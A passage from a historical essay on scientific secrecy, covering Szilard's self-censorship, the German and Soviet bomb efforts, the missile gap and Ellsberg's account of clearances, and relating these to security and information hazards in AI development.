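Szilard kept trying after war broke out, with more success. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. Fermi was about to publish a measurement suggesting that carbon would be useful in a reactor, and he lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually persuaded him to hold it back. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard got him to delay publication.

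In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. According to APS News (2024), the discoverers of plutonium submitted two papers on their discovery in early 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them after the war.

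### Did the silence slow Germany?

A reactor of the kind these physicists planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart therefore suggests that the war might have gone differently if Fermi had published his figure for carbon.

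Park, Herzele and Koeth give good reasons to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross section, measured here in millibarns (mb), and lower is better. German theory held that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 mb. Bothe measured 9.2 mb for his graphite. To work out the figure for pure carbon, he burned a sample, measured the ash at 1.7 mb, and subtracted it to get 7.5 mb, with an error of about 1 mb either way. But the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and some of it had escaped during the burning, so Bothe attributed to carbon some absorption that boron had caused. He had also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as Fermi did, which threw both men's figures off by about a fifth.

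Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0 mb, close to the modern value of about 3.2. Park and colleagues think this was luck, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project, had in any case already predicted 3.0 from theory. Within months of Bothe's experiment, another German, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron. The German army also knew about the boron by the time of its February 1942 review, and rejected graphite because it thought making a purer kind was practically impossible. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of all kinds of coke. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority rating in the war economy.

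Fermi's paper might have made Bothe suspect his graphite a few months earlier, but it would not have given Germany the coke. So it is hard to credit Szilard's campaign with stopping a German reactor. Secrecy within the German project may have done more harm. The army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's result and the better scattering value Bothe used in 1944, Bothe would have got 5.0 mb, almost exactly the figure the Manhattan Project relied on.

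Withholding Fermi's result also affected friendly countries. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water. The British followed them and thought carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans corrected them.

Turner's plutonium paper had a better chance of being useful to Germany, because German scientists were still reading American journals. *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) quotes a report that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote after visiting Copenhagen in March 1941. He had found the *Physical Review* there complete up to the issue of 15 January, copied the most important papers and arranged for the German embassy to photograph later issues. He also reported that no news of Fermi's research had arrived since the war began. The restraint therefore closed a channel that Germany was using. But according to Ord, German scientists had worked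 out the plutonium route by July 1940, about two months after Turner. A draft patent that Weizsäcker wrote in 1941 describes a plutonium bomb.

Katja Grace, who studied Szilard as a possible model for people worried about AI, reached a similarly modest conclusion. According to *New report* (2015), a summary of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference in practice, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that nobody knew in 1940 that Germany would fall behind, and that withholding a few papers was a small sacrifice to guard against the risk.

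### Deciding what to hold back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of caution a general vocabulary in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and three of the kinds he described apply well to the bomb. A data hazard comes from detailed information, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a competent group could develop by itself, such as the one in Turner's paper. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people could already have found. Someone looking for a way to do harm has too many leads to follow, so it helps them to learn which one experts take seriously. Censors can create this hazard themselves, because an obvious effort to hide something also draws attention to it.

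Governments can practise selective secrecy, withholding dangerous technical details while opening a programme's aims, risks and decisions to scrutiny. The case for secrecy therefore doesn't imply that they should keep whole programmes secret. Gregory Lewis, who disputed Kantrowitz's theory of decay, took a related approach to biology with several colleagues in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They advised scientists to consider how much a result would help people with good and bad intentions, then release it in the way that most favours those with good intentions. This is sometimes called differential disclosure. For example, a researcher might tell vaccine makers about a weakness without publishing the method for exploiting it.

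The US National Academies had tried to draw such a line for universities in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Their panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It advised against restricting university research unless a technology met four conditions:

- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between the basic science and its use.
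- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or any other friendly country that has it guards it equally well.

The fourth condition would have been hard to apply in 1940. Turner's idea looked like an American secret in May. By July it no longer was, but no American could have known that. Anyone deciding whether to publish has to guess what a rival knows, because the rival is usually hiding it.

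### The argument for locking down AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent case for strict AI secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI within a few years and thought that American companies guarded their work far too weakly given its military importance. He wanted to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. He also wanted to protect the research methods, which would help a rival train its own model. He argued that no company on its own could hold off a determined state, and he expected the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

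Safety was part of his reasoning. A developer that is well ahead has time to slow down when a model behaves dangerously, but one whose work has just been stolen may feel that it doesn't. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the lessons of atomic spying for AI policy, makes the same point and adds that spying tends to increase hostility between competitors. People who care about safety may therefore want to prevent theft even if they don't mind which company wins.

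*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, addressed the narrower problem of protecting weights. It listed 38 ways an attacker might obtain them and defined five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The researchers thought nobody could yet reach the highest level, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so. Most of the security measures restrict access to the weights and the machines that hold them, so a company could adopt these measures and still publish its safety tests. A national project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected would restrict access to much more.

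Theft is a problem for AI companies. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. If so, guards around OpenAI's laboratory would not have helped much, because OpenAI sells access to that output.

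Judging from the wartime record, Ord thinks that even an AI group as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that developers can't plan to race ahead and then use their lead to make AI safe, so they have to do capabilities and safety research together. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied on the bomb with such success, and that it may have had unusual advantages.

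How much a rival gains from theft also depends on what is holding it back. The essay on espionage suggests that if progress comes mainly from building larger models, stolen ideas will matter less, although engineering details could still help. Some expertise is also hard to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The essay warns that secrecy also harms safety, because it makes AI systems harder for others to understand and can drive conscientious scientists away from a project.

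### What got out of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's security staff handled about 1,500 cases of loose talk, 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 suspected cases of sabotage, according to the history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

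The most damaging spies passed on secrets deliberately, and security staff did not stop them in time. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave Soviet intelligence detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb, mainly because they believed in communism. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded Soviet messages. After the war, the Soviets estimated that their spies had supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

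Fuchs and the other spies passed on detailed technical information. Soviet physicists had believed that a reactor would need enriched uranium, but in 1943 they learned from stolen documents that it would not. They also learned about plutonium from espionage. The Soviet Union copied the American plutonium design for its first bomb, which it tested in 1949. It had received the design from two separate sources, which reassured its scientists that the documents were not an American trick.

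People usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that it could have built one within a few years anyway, but that even a slight gain may have mattered strategically. The essay also claims that the Manhattan Project's leaders put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of preventing espionage. If so, this seriously weakens the usual defence of secrecy, because effort spent on keeping Congress out left less for stopping spies. The leaders were not solely to blame, though, since several agencies shared the work of catching spies and the project needed talented scientists too badly to be choosy about them.

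Some clues came from the secrecy itself. Georgii Flerov's deduction, for example, rested on the missing fission papers. Ord writes that Soviet scientists also noticed when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from American journals, and he doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided this. A Soviet discovery about uranium, published in the *Physical Review* in 1940, drew no American response, which was also suspicious.

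Groves wanted a public account, the Smyth Report, partly so that officials could make clear which subjects were permitted and which were forbidden once thousands of employees left the project. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of the reaction absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

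Historians disagree about how much the rest of the report gave away. Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what Soviet spies had already reported. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the essay on espionage, thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong. Groves had concentrated on the most advanced technical secrets, but the Soviet programme also had to train thousands of engineers, who could use the report as a textbook and a checklist. Other scientists could fill some of the report's gaps themselves. Physics Today (2012) describes young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who started from the report in late 1945 and reasoned their way into subjects it had left out.

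Germany learned very little by comparison. Historians have found hardly any successful German spying on the project, although the evidence is thin. Heisenberg told Nazi leaders in June 1942 that many of the best American laboratories were working on the problem, so he knew there was a large effort, but he evidently didn't know how far it had progressed. When the captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima, they were astonished, because they had believed they were ahead of the Allies.

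During the war, the same system worked well against Germany but badly against the Soviet Union, which was an ally. Germany had little chance of recruiting sympathetic scientists in America, while the Soviet Union had many admirers there and in Britain. An AI company that wants to learn from this should probably think less about keeping outsiders out and more about who on its staff might have a reason to help someone else.

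### The report in Briggs's files

Secrecy also kept information from people on the American side who needed it. By the summer of 1941, British scientists were well ahead in the theory of the bomb. In July, a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was practical and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The British sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, who ran the US government's small uranium committee.

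Briggs filed the report away and didn't show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He then told Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley about the results directly, and the two pressed for action in Washington. The Americans badly needed the report's findings on fast neutrons. For two years they had not considered a bomb that used them, and a slow-neutron bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the uranium could react.

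In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy with access to British government files, sent Moscow a summary of the same report. Ord thinks it arrived around when American scientists learned of the findings, perhaps slightly earlier.

Briggs's committee was badly run and short of money, so it might have failed to act on an open report too. But if the findings had been published in a journal, Lawrence could have read them without anyone's permission. In a closed system, one official's inaction could hold up a whole programme. The delay probably lasted only a month or two, and the American uranium plants cost over 40 times the report's estimate. Still, the timing of the United States' major commitment to the bomb mattered a great deal, because the country spent more than a hundred times as much on it in the three years afterwards as in the three years before.

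### Measuring how much delay secrecy buys

The time between two countries' first bombs is a poor measure of how well secrecy worked, because money, factories and uranium mattered as well as knowledge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain took seven years, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of the design.

It makes more sense to look at one secret at a time. A secret delays a rival only after the rival is ready to use it, and only until the rival steals it or works it out. Let P be the date on which scientists would have published a fact, L the date on which the rival actually learned it, and N the date from which the rival could have used it. Then:

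delay = (the later of L and N) − (the later of P and N)

Estimates of how long secrecy delayed rivals can vary widely, as Turner's plutonium paper shows. If the paper would otherwise have appeared in June 1940, secrecy delayed German scientists by a month at most, because they had the idea by July. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943. If they could have used the idea straight away in June 1940, secrecy delayed them by two years and nine months. But the Soviet government cut back its nuclear work when Germany invaded in 1941, and gave it moderate support again only in 1943. If Soviet scientists could not have used the idea before January 1943, the delay was only two months.

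The estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union two years has a similar weakness. It rests mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 rather than in August 1945, when the Smyth Report came out. But the Soviet programme was also short of uranium, and stocks captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If the reactor would have had to wait for uranium anyway, knowing about plutonium early saved less time than the gap between those dates.

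Better evidence would therefore include dated records from the rival's side, showing when its scientists learned each fact and what else they were waiting for. For AI, investigators would need to know when a competitor obtained a secret method, whether it stole the method or found it independently, and whether it had the computing power to use it. A company that discovers a theft may still not know whether the competitor's method came from that theft or whether the competitor could use it.

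The calculation should also include how much secrecy slows the country that imposes it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook for people who classify nuclear information, lists duplicated work and lost ideas among the drawbacks of secrecy. It also reports a claim that the United States increased its lead in microwave electronics and computing after it released its wartime research in 1946. If Szilard was right that compartmentalisation delayed the Manhattan Project by eighteen months, the delay was about as long as the time spying is supposed to have saved the Soviet Union.

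## Did secrecy keep mistaken beliefs about a race alive?

Governments hide their weaknesses as carefully as their strengths, and a country that decides against building a weapon rarely announces it. Its rival may therefore keep racing when no one else is. Such mistakes usually start with the other country's secrecy, which critics at home can do nothing about. Belfield mostly criticises what happens next, when people on one's own side learn the truth and don't tell those still acting on the old belief. Secrecy at home probably prolonged belief in the missile gap, but there is much less evidence that it prolonged the race against Germany.

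### The German bomb

According to Ord, Germany had made a moderate political commitment to nuclear work by 1939, earlier than the United States. But it never went much further, and in June 1942 Nazi leaders decided not to attempt an industrial programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the raw materials and workers. German scientists carried on with reactor research. Ord thinks they had probably not considered a uranium bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would have exploded properly.

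Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, eight months before Germany decided to drop out, so even perfect intelligence could not have revealed that decision to him then. With such intelligence, he could have learned of it in the summer of 1942, before the government spent most of the roughly $1.8 billion that the project cost over its last three years. But the decision was a German secret, and more openness in Washington would not have revealed it.

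Allied fears of a German bomb were reasonable given what officials knew. According to HistoryNet, they knew that German uranium research had a two-year head start, and that Germany had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied raids damaged it. The rebuilding was ambiguous evidence, because a country that only wanted a small research reactor would have rebuilt the plant too.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear scientists, uranium and documents. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) explains that the team worked under Groves's command. He therefore controlled both the American bomb project and the search for evidence about whether Germany was building a bomb. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team reached Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given several leading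 scientists university posts. The captured scientists would not talk, but the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found a large collection of papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later describing them as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

Groves was pleased but not surprised. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) quotes a letter in which he told Allied headquarters that the papers tended "to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". The papers also showed that German scientists had needed a certificate of urgency to buy two slide rules. If the Germans were behind, Groves could simply conclude that the Allies were winning the race, but Goudsmit's evidence supported the stronger conclusion that there was hardly any race.

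It is less clear how many people at Los Alamos knew that Germany had no bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard this from a British colleague that autumn and left. One of Belfield's readers argued that the other scientists there had the same information and stayed. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any remaining reason to fear a German bomb, but the laboratory kept working and tested its weapon in July.

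Secrecy about the Strasbourg papers can't be the main reason the project continued. By late 1944 the United States had another enemy, Japan, to use the bomb against, and it had already paid for much of the work. Separating uranium isotopes took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Building the plant accounted for 89% of the cost of gaseous diffusion, the method that did most of the separation, so stopping near the end would have saved little. If Groves had told everyone at Los Alamos what Goudsmit had found, more people might have resigned, and the argument about using the bomb on Japan might have started earlier, but this probably wouldn't have stopped the bomb.

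### How the missile gap began

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) collects official histories of the missile gap and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the gap to an earlier false alarm about bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés counted 28 Soviet Bison long-range bombers at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. By 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, forecast 500 bombers within four or five years.

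Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then looked at the tail numbers on photographed aircraft. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, but the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies gave up the bomber forecast, and in November they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, they had no solid evidence for this. Air Force analysts had originally reasoned that an enemy planning to destroy American forces and cities would need about 500 bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts kept their assumption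 about Soviet aims, looked for another weapon that fitted it, and essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" while keeping the number.

In the same month, a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Kaplan writes that the committee's members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts. Even so, the members' reputations made the danger look better established than it was.

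### Who could check the numbers

In 1958 an outsider came close to exposing the error. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, the company that made the American Atlas missile, and had heard from Air Force contacts that people at the CIA were hiding Soviet missile tests. He and Senator Stuart Symington complained to Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, who told them that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. Lanphier saw that six tests could not produce the 100 working missiles that the official forecast implied by 1959 or 1960, and he thought the count of tests must be too low. The forecast was actually too high, as Dulles's staff accepted over the following months. Lanphier had a commercial interest in a large Soviet threat and drew the wrong conclusion, but he found the contradiction after learning just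 one secret number.

Most of the administration's critics had less to go on. Kaplan says that nobody in the Senate knew about the U-2, the spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, or about the wide disagreements among the intelligence agencies. His second claim is too strong. According to one of the official histories, Dulles told a Senate hearing in January 1960 that Air Force analysts expected considerably more Soviet missiles than he did, particularly after 1962. Some senators therefore knew of a dissent, but one that made the danger look greater.

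Eisenhower had good reasons for doubt. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned how many false assumptions had gone into it. When Symington warned him in August 1958 that he was being misled, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources couldn't know everything that senior officials knew. He was right, but he did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests, so Symington could not tell whether Eisenhower was well informed or complacent.

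The clearest case of secrecy at home keeping a correction from experts who needed it involved RAND, which advised the Air Force. After 1958, the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors, including RAND. Forecasts of Soviet missile numbers happened to peak that year. RAND analysts then got their figures from the Air Force, and few of them knew that other agencies had lowered theirs. They tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. That seemed a generous allowance for error, but Army and Navy intelligence expected only 50.

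The Air Force also withheld evidence from other agencies. In February 1960 its analysts briefed the national intelligence board on a long list of suspected launch sites, but did not give the supporting data to the committee responsible for missile intelligence. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it from his own service. By April a working group had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed the known test range, rated no other site as probable and only four as possible, and thought most of the rest doubtful or wrong. Secrecy had kept a weak claim from being examined, but the examination did not persuade the Air Force, which raised its forecast later that year.

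### The two estimates of 1961

Retellings often confuse two National Intelligence Estimates from 1961. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) appeared on 7 June. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) followed on 21 September and made the main correction. The table compares their figures for Soviet ICBM launchers with the previous year's forecasts, taken from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

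| Estimate | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no separate figure | about 50 |
| Later count for mid-1961 | 4 | | |

In June, the test range was still the only ICBM launch site the analysts could identify for certain. In an annex, the CIA (1961) acknowledged that estimates of Soviet missile strength relied much more on indirect evidence than estimates of bomber strength did. The State Department's intelligence chief thought 75 to 125 launchers likely and 200 possible. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected the total to reach 1,450 by 1966.

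The agencies disagreed mainly about what the failure to find missile sites meant. Most could not tell whether Soviet security was hiding the sites or there were few to find. The Air Force treated the secrecy as evidence of a large programme, arguing that Soviet efforts to hide it "indicate the importance which they attach to their growing missile capability". The Army and Navy replied that the missile was enormous and depended on railways, so American intelligence would have noticed any substantial construction.

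Their disagreement was largely about the chance of detecting a site. If each launch complex has a chance d of being found, independently of the others, the chance of missing all n of them is (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose a large programme has 12 complexes and a small one has 3. The detection rates below are also invented:

- If d is 25%, the chance of finding nothing is 3% for the large programme and 42% for the small one. An empty search is about 13 times as likely if the programme is small.
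- If d is 5%, the chances are 54% and 86%. An empty search is then only 1.6 times as likely if the programme is small, so it tells the analyst very little.

Soviet secrecy therefore gave the Air Force a fair reason to think its searches could miss weapons that existed. But finding nothing was not evidence of a large force. It would have been such evidence only if the Soviets hid a large force more carefully than a small one, and a government bluffing about its strength has good reason to hide a small force too.

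Better evidence was already arriving. In August 1960 the first successful satellite in the secret CORONA programme photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

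The September estimate still treated the Soviet Union as a threat. It confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The agencies had given almost the same figure in June, with less confidence.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, later recalled that the 1961 estimate had put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs. Belfield repeats this figure and attributes it to the June estimate. Neither estimate gives four as the size of the force. According to one of the histories in Bird and Bird, analysts later derived that number by studying the whole Soviet programme. Officials in September 1961 knew the gap was imaginary, but they did not know how small the Soviet force was.

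### How long the correction stayed secret

Belfield argues that the high classification of the September 1961 estimate kept the myth of a missile gap going, but the secret did not last long. Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to promote the myth, reported in *The Washington Post* that the Soviets had "well under 50" ICBMs. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech showing that the government knew there was no gap.

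Secrecy did more harm between 1958 and 1960, because people leaked alarming figures more readily than reassuring ones. Air Force estimates reached sympathetic senators, and Khrushchev claimed in 1959 that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, while much of the evidence against it was secret.

Eisenhower could have published the range of the agencies' forecasts without revealing how they collected their evidence. Voters would have learned that some official analysts saw no missile gap. In 1957 the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, and the Army and Navy later expected the Soviets to have 50. Voters might not have trusted the Army and Navy analysts, because those services competed with the Air Force for money and gained from a low estimate. CIA and Air Force officials dismissed the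 low figures partly for that reason. Even so, a public disagreement would have made it harder to present the gap as an established fact.

Publication alone could not have established the truth, though, since even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high. The decisive evidence came from a secret satellite programme and a spy whose life depended on secrecy. The Soviets had already stopped the U-2 flights by shooting one down in May 1960. Gilpatric's speech suggests that a government can reasonably publish its conclusion while protecting its sources. This approach has drawbacks too. The speech came during a Soviet party congress and embarrassed Khrushchev, and Belfield thinks it may have contributed to the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

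### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration closed the programme and destroyed the stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soviet officials believed that American scientists were ahead in genetics and assumed that the United States would cheat. Partly for this reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

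The American decision to give up biological weapons was public, but the Soviets did not believe it, and the Convention had no inspection system that might have changed their minds. This is closer to the problem that worried Bohr, who did not expect promises to work without mutual openness. Soviet secrecy probably made the mistake harder to correct, since independent scientists and journalists could not ask what evidence there was of American cheating. But the programme also had a large military and industrial lobby with a stake in its growth, and its supporters may have found the American threat convincing because they needed one to justify the programme.

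### Was it reasonable to race?

Belfield's critics are right about the start of the atomic bomb programme, and he accepts this. In 1941 even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would get the bomb first could have justified a very large effort.

Some feared rivals were real. Soviet physicists were studying a hydrogen bomb before President Truman approved the American effort in January 1950, over the objections of some of his scientific advisers. In August 1953 they tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion. American officials could also be too complacent. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. He had worked at the wartime uranium plant in Tennessee and could not accept that another country had matched it. An expert who dismissed every alarm as another missile gap would make the same kind of mistake.

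The hindsight objection is a good defence of starting a programme, but a weaker one of continuing for years without asking what evidence would justify stopping. The CIA faced this problem in 1958, when Soviet ICBM tests slowed and its analysts could not decide how long to wait before concluding that no large force was coming.

The Soviets had made 10 ICBM tests by November 1958, and a panel of outside experts advising Dulles expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", a sharp change from the earlier belief in a crash effort. Its members still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was far too high. But they had compared a prediction with what happened and changed their view, all in secret. People inside a closed programme can therefore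 test whether a race is real, if someone asks them to and gives them the evidence.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Secrecy, fear, rivalry between the services and competition for budgets all encouraged belief in a missile gap. Historians can separate their effects by comparing people who had similar interests but different access to information, or the same access but different interests.

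The June 1961 estimate illustrates the second comparison. The Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence chiefs all contributed to it, but their figures ranged from "a few" launchers to at least 120. Secrecy at home does not easily explain that spread. Each service's figure suited its budget interests, but its officers may also have sincerely held different views of Soviet aims. Internal Air Force papers could help distinguish these explanations if they showed whether analysts raised their estimates before or after commanders decided how many missiles to request.

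The first comparison is between RAND analysts, who lost access to the national estimates after 1958, and CIA analysts, who kept it. Dated drafts of RAND studies would show whether the two groups' assumptions began to diverge then. Historians would also need to know whether RAND analysts changed their recommendations once they saw the lower figures. If they kept recommending the same forces, losing the estimates had made little difference.

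Distribution lists would also help answer this question. The June 1961 estimate went to the White House, the National Security Council, the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI, but the list includes no congressional committee. Even after the missile gap had closed, Kennedy limited who could see the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), and recipients had orders not to reveal that it existed.

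The most useful documents on the German bomb would show who received Goudsmit's findings and whether anyone with the power to stop the Manhattan Project discussed doing so. Some of these may still be secret. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a revisionist history of German wartime science, reports that many documents about Alsos in Goudsmit's files remain classified.

For the Soviet biological programme, what matters most is when leaders began to doubt Nixon's announcement. If records from the early 1970s show serious doubts before they approved the expansion, fear of American cheating was probably a real cause, but doubts that appear only afterwards look more like an excuse.

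## Do secrets improve or distort an expert's judgement?

Access to secrets should help experts by giving them facts that outsiders lack, but it may also change how they weigh those facts and whether they still listen to anyone else. RAND in the late 1950s is a useful first case because its analysts argued freely and were still wrong about the missile gap.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Daniel Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, reading secret studies seventy hours a week, and joined the permanent staff the following year. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, he describes colleagues who felt they were literally working to save the world and believed they understood the danger better than the generals or even the president. Ellsberg and another young analyst didn't join the generous retirement plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. At dinner parties the men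 gathered in corners to talk about secrets, and after the meal their wives, who had no clearances, went to another room.

RAND allowed blunt disagreement. At his first meeting Ellsberg, the youngest person there, ventured an opinion, and the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted. But RAND's analysts had mostly read the same secret estimates, so they rarely questioned the Soviet threat itself. Ellsberg later wrote that his clearances had been his "undoing".

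The glamour he describes has some experimental support. In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) found that keeping an organisation's secrets makes people feel higher in status, which improves their well-being, but also more isolated, which harms it.

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, asked Ellsberg for advice on Vietnam. Ellsberg also warned him about the fifteen or twenty special clearances he would soon receive. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning, in which Ellsberg said that a newly cleared official goes through four stages:

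1. He is exhilarated to have so much new information.
2. Almost as quickly, he feels like a fool for having analysed and criticised presidents' decisions without it, and for not noticing that people he knew had it. This lasts about two weeks.
3. He forgets that he ever lacked the information, and thinks that everyone who still lacks it is a fool.
4. After two or three years he learns that it leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can.

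Ellsberg thought the harm came before the fourth stage. When an official listens to someone without the clearances, he keeps asking himself what that person would say if they knew what he knows. This is so tiring that he eventually stops listening. He also has to hide what he knows, so he thinks mainly about what he wants the other person to believe. He becomes "incapable of learning from most people in the world", even those with far more experience of the subject. In *Secrets*, Ellsberg compares secret information to Circe's potion, which turned shipwrecked men into swine who could no longer help one another find their way home.

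This is Ellsberg's own recollection, published more than thirty years later, after he had become famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. But he said he had seen the same thing in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. His account also fits with Oppenheimer's complaint that responsible outsiders stop offering opinions when they think somebody else knows the truth, though if Ellsberg is right, insiders would not have listened to those opinions anyway.

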